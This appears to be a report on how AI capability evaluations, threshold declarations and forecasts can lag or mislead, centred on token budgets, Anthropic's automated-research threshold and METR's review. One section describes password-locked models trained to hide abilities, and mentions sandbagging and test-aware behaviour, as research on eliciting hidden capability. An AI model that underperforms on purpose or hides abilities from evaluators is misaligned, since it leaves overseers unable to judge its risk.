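Larger token budgets matter most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week of work takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours to break through, and no model did so with fewer than 30 million tokens.

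The same effect explains why the 80% time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks jumped from 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. At the smaller budget, horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months, so a sevenfold difference is equivalent to about 13 months of progress. If the budget had been the only obstacle, 20 times as many tokens should have made the horizon about 20 times longer. It grew only sevenfold, so the models must have had other limits too.

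The token budget also affects forecasts of when a model will cross a threshold. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A forecaster who used the smaller budget would underestimate both current horizons and how fast they are growing.

### Experiments with a known hidden ability

In an ordinary evaluation, the evaluators don't know a model's full ability, so they can't tell how much of it they have brought out. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding an ability they could measure. They trained models that were good at a task to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They could measure the full ability with the password, and they then tried to recover it without the password through further training.

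The tasks included programming, maths, finding errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. When answers were long, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model can learn less from a one-letter answer. Examples from one subject often restored performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

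Poor examples worked much less well, no matter how many there were. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with a model better than anyone who could write examples for it.

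The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and finding errors, as long as the locked model already succeeded sometimes. It worked less well in maths when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because it then produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

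Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than those in the experiments. The researchers had trained their models to be good at each task shortly before hiding the skill, which may have made it easier to recover. In a test with very small models, unlocking an ability took two to four times as many examples when the model had learned to hide it from the start of training rather than later. The experiments also didn't include tools or scaffolds. They do show that fine-tuning often recovers a hidden ability, so a failure after serious fine-tuning is better evidence that a model lacks the ability than a failure after prompting alone.

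A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In either case, more budget would not necessarily raise its score. Anthropic looks for signs of sandbagging and tests versions of its models without safety training, so that it doesn't mistake a refusal for inability. Greenblatt and colleagues did not make their locked models resist elicitation, so their results can't show how well fine-tuning would work on a model that resists.

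### When does the gap cancel in a ranking?

Write a model's score as $x=\theta-g$, where $\theta$ is what it could do with the best elicitation an attacker could realistically manage and $g$ is the gap. The difference between two models' scores is then

$$x_1-x_2=(\theta_1-\theta_2)-(g_1-g_2)$$

Equal gaps cancel, as any shared error does, while a verdict on one model has to deal with the whole of $g$.

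Alder and Birch, the hypothetical models from earlier, solved 68 and 85 of the 100 hacking exercises. Suppose the threshold is 95. If better tools let each model solve another 12, Birch stays 17 ahead but crosses the threshold with 97. If the tools instead add 20 to Alder's total and 2 to Birch's, Alder overtakes Birch, 88 to 87, and neither reaches the threshold.

AISI gave seven models the same token budgets on two simulated networks. The order was mostly stable, with each new generation beating the one before. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on a 32-step network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

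In tests it ran with the security company Irregular, AISI found that newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did. The gap between score and ability was therefore larger for the models with higher scores. In that case, a small budget understates the leader's advantage but doesn't change the ranking. On individual tasks, however, newer models did worse than their predecessors roughly 10–30% of the time, depending on the test suite.

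AISI has sometimes deliberately kept the token budget low. Without a limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often on its narrow hacking tasks that AISI couldn't calculate their time horizons. Using the limit and a simple scaffold made the horizons measurable and comparable, though the results understated what the models could do. That is a sensible way to track progress, but the scores are unsuitable for ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold.

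When models are tested under unequal conditions, it can be harder to tell which is better than whether either has crossed a threshold. In the laboratory-planning trials, people using Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical errors on average, and those using the older Opus 4.5 made 5.6. Both groups made far more than the 1.8 errors that would have counted as a warning. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so the results don't establish which model was more helpful. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched computing budgets over a wide range, which would remove at least one source of unequal conditions.

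### How much should evaluators allow for the gap?

To rule out a threshold, evaluators have to show that a model would fall short of it even after allowing for the gap between its test score and its ability. In the kernel task, the experimental scaffold multiplied Opus 4.6's best result by 2.25. If evaluators applied the same factor to other models, they could rule out a 300-fold speed-up only for a model that scored below 133 with the standard scaffold. They could not rule it out for Opus 4.5, which scored 252. But the factor comes from one model and one task, and nobody knows whether a better scaffold would have raised it to 3 or 5.

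Developers reduce the problem by using the most favourable results they have. Anthropic tests several versions of a model from different points in its training and counts the highest score any of them reached. Developers still need a smaller allowance for ability the tests missed, and they usually set it by judgement. Anthropic, for example, asked in a staff survey about three more months of work on scaffolds and tools. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, it wrote that models with highly effective scaffolding might plausibly be close to its research threshold, but it didn't estimate how much such scaffolding would add.

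AISI is trying to replace some of this judgement with measurement. It is working on "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget grows, and on ways to predict expensive runs from cheaper ones. McFadyen and colleagues measured whether a score $y$ was still rising at the end of a run with

$$g_{\text{cap}}=\frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

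This is the recent rate of improvement, in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. They described growth as weak if the rate was below 1, meaning the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two extra successes out of 500 would put a model above that cutoff. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one extra success would do so. A flat curve on a small benchmark is therefore unreliable evidence. It also applies only to the scaffold in use, and a different one might make the curve rise again.

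Critics say developers don't explain their allowances well enough for anyone to check them. Stelling and colleagues gave one developer 75%, a high mark by their standards, for its justification that its elicitation matches what attackers could do. The developer had promised to scale its efforts to the attackers' resources in each threat model, but Stelling and colleagues still wanted it to state those resources and how much computing power it used for fine-tuning. *Frontier Lag* goes further and argues that a claim about a model's capabilities without details of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

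Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", under which protections begin at a lower level of ability than the one currently thought dangerous. A developer can set that level using its allowance for the gap between measured and actual ability. If it allowed for a sevenfold gap, as in AISI's hacking tests, it could not rule out that any model with a measured horizon above 2 hours had crossed a 14-hour threshold. At the pace of progress AISI measured, the developer would have to act about a year before its own tests reached the threshold. If the true gap were only twofold, that would be about eight months earlier than necessary. A smaller allowance avoids this, but it may become too small, because falling prices per token will let attackers afford larger token budgets than evaluators had in mind.

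## Why do verdicts change late?

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. On 10 November, it declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which requires progress at double the earlier rate. In between, METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the declaration.

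Much of the delay came because the threshold measures the speed of progress, which evaluators can measure only after some progress has happened. The estimates were also so close to 2 that small changes in the data, or in how Anthropic described them, could change the verdict.

### What counts as a doubling

A model would meet the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, but Anthropic did not think its newest model was close to that. The verdict therefore depended on whether the pace of progress had doubled, or was expected to, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speedup. According to Zinner, Anthropic compares the current pace both with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

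The choice of baseline alone can decide the verdict. Suppose an index normally rose 15 points a year before AI helped much, and 18 points a year during its fastest stretch. A new pace of 32 points a year would be more than double the normal rate but less than double the fastest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, reads the policy as requiring double the fastest sustained rate.

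### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

The table shows how the published positions changed. The documents did not all judge the same thing.

| Date (2026) | Document | What it judged | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | Research up to 15 July | Sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share-sale filing | Its ability to notice acceleration | May notice only afterwards |
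| 2 November | First amended filing | The company's near future | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | Research up to 15 July | Crossing plausible |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | One model | Not met, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | Expected models and overall pace | Met |

In the August report, Anthropic relied on leading indicators, early signs of faster progress that appear before it shows in finished models. The company was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but it believed AI had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

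Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report that it gave to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private version's leading indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

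The next changes came in the prospectus Anthropic wrote as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was the first version. Zinner compared the passage on acceleration in three successive versions. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

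METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) between the two amendments. The evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that it had not. A day later, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's public findings and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

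### METR's measurement of the pace

METR's review of the August report was part of a larger investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staffing and the use of AI, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's disclosure that it took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

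METR used the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, for its main public estimate. It compared the index's slope after October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
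| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Brinsa reports that changing the assumed distribution could move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So the data could not establish whether the true ratio was above or below 2.

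Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. This matters for the policy's own comparison because double the pace of a slow period might be less than double the fastest sustained rate.

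All these figures concern well-specified tasks, not open-ended research.

METR based its judgement on more than the index, but outsiders can't see most of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redacted material included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

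Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the verdict. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain how to put it together. But readers could have checked METR's reasoning. METR acknowledged that readers instead had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

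METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, and that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old pace, that 80% would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the old pace.

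Anthropic's staff did not agree on what caused the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Both can be right, and an index of finished models can't separate the two effects.

Cotra worked backwards from the doubling to how much faster researchers would have to work. Progress comes partly from growth in training compute and partly from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and algorithms normally contribute a share $f$ of total progress, then algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of

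$$A=1+\frac{1}{f}$$

to double the total. If algorithms contribute half, the factor is 3, and if they contribute two-thirds, it is 2.5. These values match Cotra's estimate of roughly 2.5 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and this computing power matter equally, labour has to grow by a factor of $A^2$, since the computing power doesn't grow faster. Cotra widened the range for $A$ to between 2 and 3 to account for the other uncertainties, so labour has to grow by a factor of 4 to 9. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settled on a factor of about 10, but stressed that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

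In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That fits Cotra's figure well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. How personal speed converts to overall progress is just as uncertain. Anthropic's earlier estimates for Mythos Preview implied that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold gain in productivity. By the same relationship, a 12-fold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.6, which is short of the threshold.

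### Waiting for the trend to show

Benchmark scores lag behind research speed because a model can be scored only after researchers have found the ideas behind it and trained it. If AI made researchers twice as productive this month, the effect would appear in the index only when the resulting models were ready.

Evaluators then need several such models to measure the new pace. Suppose an index rises at a steady new rate, and $n$ models come out at even intervals over $T$ years. If each model's score has a typical error of $\sigma$ points, the measured slope has a standard error of about

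$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{12}}{T\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose each score has an error of 3 points, one new model comes out each month, and the old pace was exactly 15 points a year. If the pace has doubled, the measured ratio of the new pace to the old after six months is 2 with a standard error of about 0.6, so a result of 1.4 or 2.6 would not be unusual. After a year, the standard error is about 0.2. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that evaluators know when the pace changed and that the index has no flaws. On the same assumptions, distinguishing a ratio of 1.97 from 2 with reasonable confidence would take more than five years of steady progress.

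A sudden jump can also look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose one new training method adds 10 points at once and progress then continues at 15 points a year. After eight months, the best model is 20 points above the starting level, just as it would be if the pace had doubled to 30 points a year. After 16 months, the gains in the two cases differ by 10 points.

Unreleased models help because they extend the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that someone who saw only public models could have argued that there was a single jump with Mythos and that the pace had not otherwise changed. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend. METR dated these models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them. Outsiders who follow only public releases get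 the same evidence later, or never if a model isn't released.

### Gaps between tests

Slow benchmarks can delay verdicts, and so can the coverage and timing of tests. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of how testers track AI danger over time. In its simulations, when testing was inadequate, testers either got biased estimates of the danger or noticed later that it had passed a threshold.

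A gap in the tests can make evaluators both underestimate a model and detect a crossing late. Suppose they have tests for danger levels 1 to 5 and for level 8, but none for 6 or 7. Models rise one level every four months, and the threshold is level 6. A model at level 7 registers as a 5, and evaluators detect the crossing only when a model reaches level 8, eight months after it happened. Tests for automated research have a similar gap. Models now pass many of the well-specified tasks, and the next clear sign would be a model that replaces the research staff.

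Infrequent assessments add to the delay. If evaluators run an assessment every $m$ months and each one has a chance $q$ of detecting a crossing that has already happened, the average delay is

$$m\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

months. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). With six months between assessments, a perfect test would detect a crossing three months late on average. A test that catches it only half the time would take nine months. Halving the interval would halve both delays. Writing and checking a report takes time too. Anthropic published the August report 30 days after the last date it covered, and METR's review followed 83 days later.

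A delay matters more when progress is fast. If Anthropic did reach double its old pace by 15 July, it made about as much progress in the 118 days from then until its declaration as it would have made in eight months at the old pace.

### Rounding and redefining near the line

METR's figures were so close to 2 that the wording mattered a lot. If the true ratio was equally likely to be above or below METR's estimate of 1.9, and the probability above that estimate falls off like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the published interval implies about a 40% chance that the ratio was above 2. An estimate of 1.97 with the same relative spread would give about 47%. Anthropic's public statement, "less than a factor of 2", accurately described its central estimate but didn't show how close to even the odds were.

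The August report and the November declaration were also about different things. In August, Anthropic described a speed-up in the period up to mid-July. In November, it based its verdict on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that the declaration and the Mythos 5.2 system card can both be true. Pace is measured across a series of models, and a company may expect a doubling before it is visible in any one model.

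Basing the verdict on expectations reduces the delay, because Anthropic doesn't have to wait a year for the trend. But it makes the verdict harder to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it. METR could examine some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them.

Outside review may also have contributed to the change, although the dates can't prove it. Anthropic wrote "may imminently meet" three days before METR published anything, but METR had already spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and questioning its staff. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote afterwards that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

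The timetable of the share sale probably affected the dates too. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the first amendment added third-quarter results along with the new text on AI safety. Anthropic filed two more amendments within the next 15 days, the last being *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). A company that has to update its prospectus this often has many chances to revise a verdict, and may face legal trouble if it leaves an outdated one in place. Anthropic may therefore seem to have changed its mind quickly in November partly because it had to write its view down more often.

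### Two other revisions

OpenAI settled its verdict on Astra in less than four weeks because it could run more evaluations on a model it already had. But Anthropic could not have used more test runs in August to find out how its models would score in October.

Outside review can also correct the evidence without changing the verdict, as it did with the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) published its original review alongside the updated one, and promised a third if changes to the final text affected its opinion. Readers can therefore see what changed and why, whereas readers of the November prospectus had to compare successive versions themselves.

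### Did the process fail or work?

The case that the threshold failed is that it was meant to give early warning, yet Anthropic may have crossed it months before declaring so. Anthropic also admitted that it had missed an acceleration before. In August, it knew that a factor above 2 was plausible but told the public only that the factor was below 2. Zinner found no separate announcement of the changed verdict in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who relied on those pages would have thought the August position was still current.

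There is also a good case that the process worked. Anthropic let critics see its private report and unreleased models' scores, and METR published its disagreement. The company then declared the threshold met while it still thought its newest model fell short, as it should under a rule that takes expectations into account. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted with approval that even the August report contained a lot that Anthropic didn't have to disclose.

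The evidence doesn't settle whether the declaration was late. If most of the researchers involved were right in July that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold, a November declaration based on future models could have been early. The criticism of the August wording holds either way, because Anthropic could have published "about 2, and possibly more" without revealing any of the data it wanted to protect.

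### The order of the models

The verdict changed even though the older models stayed in the same order. Adding unreleased models to the trend put new entries near the top of the list. In the August report, Anthropic could state plainly that the unreleased Model 2 was more capable than Mythos 5, while it hedged in private about whether progress had doubled.

The ratio of two slopes is much more sensitive to the scale than a ranking is. Suppose a company's best model scores 100, 110 and 130 in three successive years. The rate of progress has doubled, from 10 points a year to 20. If the hardest benchmarks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, the last score might be 122 instead, and the ratio falls to 1.2. If they are further apart, it might be 139, and the ratio rises to 2.9. The newest model ranks first and the oldest last in all three cases.

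## How well have people forecast threshold crossings?

To predict when models will reach a threshold, a forecaster starts from a measured level, so an error in the level becomes an error in the date. If an ability doubles every $D$ months and the forecaster has the level wrong by a factor of $k$, the date is wrong by

$$D\log_2 k$$

months. With a doubling time of four months, a factor-of-two error in a model's measured level moves the crossing by four months, and a factor-of-four error about where the danger begins moves it by eight. If both errors point the same way, the forecast is a year out. A ranking of today's models carries neither error, because it needs no threshold and a shared error in level cancels.

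Four months is close to current estimates of the doubling time for time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models released since 2024. Over 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was 196 days. The table converts three errors in level into errors in date. ErnestScribbler found that unusually fast or slow human testers could shift every horizon by the factor used in the middle column.

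| Doubling time | Wrong by 2× | Wrong by 2.3× | Wrong by 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.9 months | 3.5 months | 5.9 months |
| 131 days | 4.3 months | 5.2 months | 8.6 months |
| 196 days | 6.4 months | 7.7 months | 12.9 months |

An error in level therefore shifts the forecast date by fewer months when progress is fast. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the threshold. Forecasters who assume doubling times of 89 days and 131 days disagree by about four months on a threshold three doublings away, and by about eight months on one six doublings away.

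In January 2026, METR moved to a larger task suite, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Extrapolated from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the old estimates predict an 8-hour horizon at the end of May 2026, and the new ones predict it in early January. Both trends include some models released after GPT-5, so neither date is a pure forecast. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The new suite moved the predicted date almost five months earlier but did not change the order of the seven models that METR lists under both suites.

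### The virology milestone

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Respondents estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then re-estimated it for thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities and predicted when models would reach them.

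One of these capabilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model did this. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected a model to do this only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then had virologists take the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025, at least five years earlier than the median forecast.

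The respondents probably misjudged how capable models already were more than how fast they were improving. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* dates the first model to beat the median expert virologist to February 2024. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 later scored 43.8%, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Someone who thought models were still well behind virologists would have put the milestone years away even if they had the rate of progress right. The test was also new, so forecasters had no past scores to extrapolate from.

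A later study found the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

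| Group of forecasters | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, five people succeeded without language models and four with them. A modest benefit is still possible with so few successes, but a true success rate of 27% would have produced about 21. The superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their past accuracy, came closest, and the virologists did worst.

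Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a test of virology knowledge but overestimated how much models would help novices with lab work, which matters more for a biological threshold.

The two surveys' risk estimates are also hard to reconcile. In the first, the median expert said that reaching the virology milestone would raise the annual risk to 1.5%. In the second, after a model had reached it, the median respondent put the risk at 0.3%, even though the question covered a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The surveys had different respondents, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but people were evidently less worried by the milestone once it had happened. After learning the trial's results, the respondents who answered again lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected that if the trial were repeated, 7% of novices using language models would succeed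 in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### Benchmark scores and risk levels in one survey

The best direct comparison comes from a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. The survey's 421 respondents predicted both benchmark scores and OpenAI's own risk classifications for the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the outcomes.

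| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, human reference = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybersecurity risk rises from low to medium | 60% likely | Yes |
| Model autonomy risk rises from low to medium | 65% likely | Yes |
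| Biological, chemical and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | 30% likely | Yes |
| Persuasion risk rises from medium to high | 40% likely | Unresolved |

On the four benchmarks scored as percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. These ranges were very well calibrated, since about 81% of them contained the result across the five benchmarks.

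Forecasters did worse on the risk levels. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The three median forecasts that can be scored average 0.26. One question, on biological risk, accounts for most of that, and three questions are far too few to establish that people can't forecast classifications.

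The comparison also makes the benchmark forecasts look a little too good, because nobody had to give a yes or no. If a policy had set a threshold of 75% on Cybench, the median forecast of 62% would have implied a no, but the outcome was 82%. With a threshold of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified, the forecast would have been yes and the outcome no. Even on RE-Bench, where the median was only 0.03 too low, it would have given the wrong answer for a threshold of 1.12. After publication, Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the answer for a 70% threshold would have changed after the year was over.

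The respondents' written reasons suggest how the classification forecasts went wrong. Many doubted that models could devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition by giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to do so. Some respondents also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risk, so they were forecasting the company's behaviour as well as its models. They gave the same reason for low Cybench forecasts. The classification doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, which used earlier models and measured only a few tasks.

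OpenAI removed persuasion as a category when it rewrote its framework in April 2025, so one of the four classification questions never got an answer. This didn't happen to any benchmark question, though OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July.

The comparison may not be repeated for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the next survey and lists its subjects as benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. It does not mention developers' risk levels.

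### Forecasts that aged within weeks

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Measured in doublings, the rise from 1.5 hours was almost nine-tenths of the growth the median expert had expected by December. METR had measured a model that already existed, so the panel had started from an outdated level, and models had not improved that much in three weeks.

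The same panel's longer forecast is harder to explain this way. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes less than one and a half doublings, or about six months at the post-2023 rate and nine months at the slower rate of 2019 to 2025. The experts must have either expected a sharp slowdown or not extrapolated the trend at all.

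Forecasters who follow the trend closely have also had to revise quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast on Planned Obsolescence of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon reported by the end of the year. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) raised the guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. At a four-month doubling time, that fourfold revision equals eight months of progress. METR's staff were uncertain too. Only ten to twelve of them answered a poll posted under *Best METR time horizons in 2026*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold. On average, they gave a 68% chance to a horizon above 16 hours by the end of the year and a 29% chance to one above 32 hours.

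Forecasters are no more certain about the doubling time. In one snapshot of Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders gave an 18% chance that it would be less than 3 months, 53% that it would be less than 4, and 5% that it would be more than 7.

Forecasts of more distant milestones have moved both later and earlier. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, pushed back their dates for highly capable AI programmers, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. In April 2026 they moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering went from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives METR's new task suite as one reason, alongside results from newer models, so part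 of the shift came from remeasuring models that already existed.

The choice of tasks can matter even more than the trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports an earlier expectation that time horizons on easily checked software tasks would be about 4 times as long as those on METR's suite. They turned out to be around 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. With a four-month doubling time, a fivefold error shifts a forecast by about nine months.

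Making a milestone concrete helps only partly. Cotra also named ten tasks in January, five that AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, but some were hard to score. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but people disputed whether an AI could write up the results well enough for a top journal, as the forecast had specified. Cotra also asked two AI models whether an AI had organised a child's birthday party from start to finish. One answered that it had probably happened without being documented, and the other that it probably hadn't happened.

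### Will Anthropic declare another threshold crossed?

In late November 2026, FutureSearch gave a 78% chance that Anthropic would make a formal determination at its next tier of risk before 21 May 2027. The question resolves to yes if Anthropic activates safeguards equivalent to that tier or publicly states that a model has crossed one of the tier's thresholds in biology and chemistry, hacking or automated research.

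Anthropic's declaration of 10 November did not count because it concerned the company as a whole, and the question is about "a model". FutureSearch notes that Anthropic increasingly assesses automated research at the level of the company, which makes it less likely to issue a statement about one model, however capable its models become.

FutureSearch therefore thought safeguards were the more likely route. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the research threshold calls for measures such as closer monitoring of AI used inside the company. In its published roadmap, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive monitoring by 1 January 2027 and a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January. The company could record the activation of safeguards in its next risk report. If it publishes as slowly as the policy permits, that report would appear in February and the following one in August, after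 the deadline.

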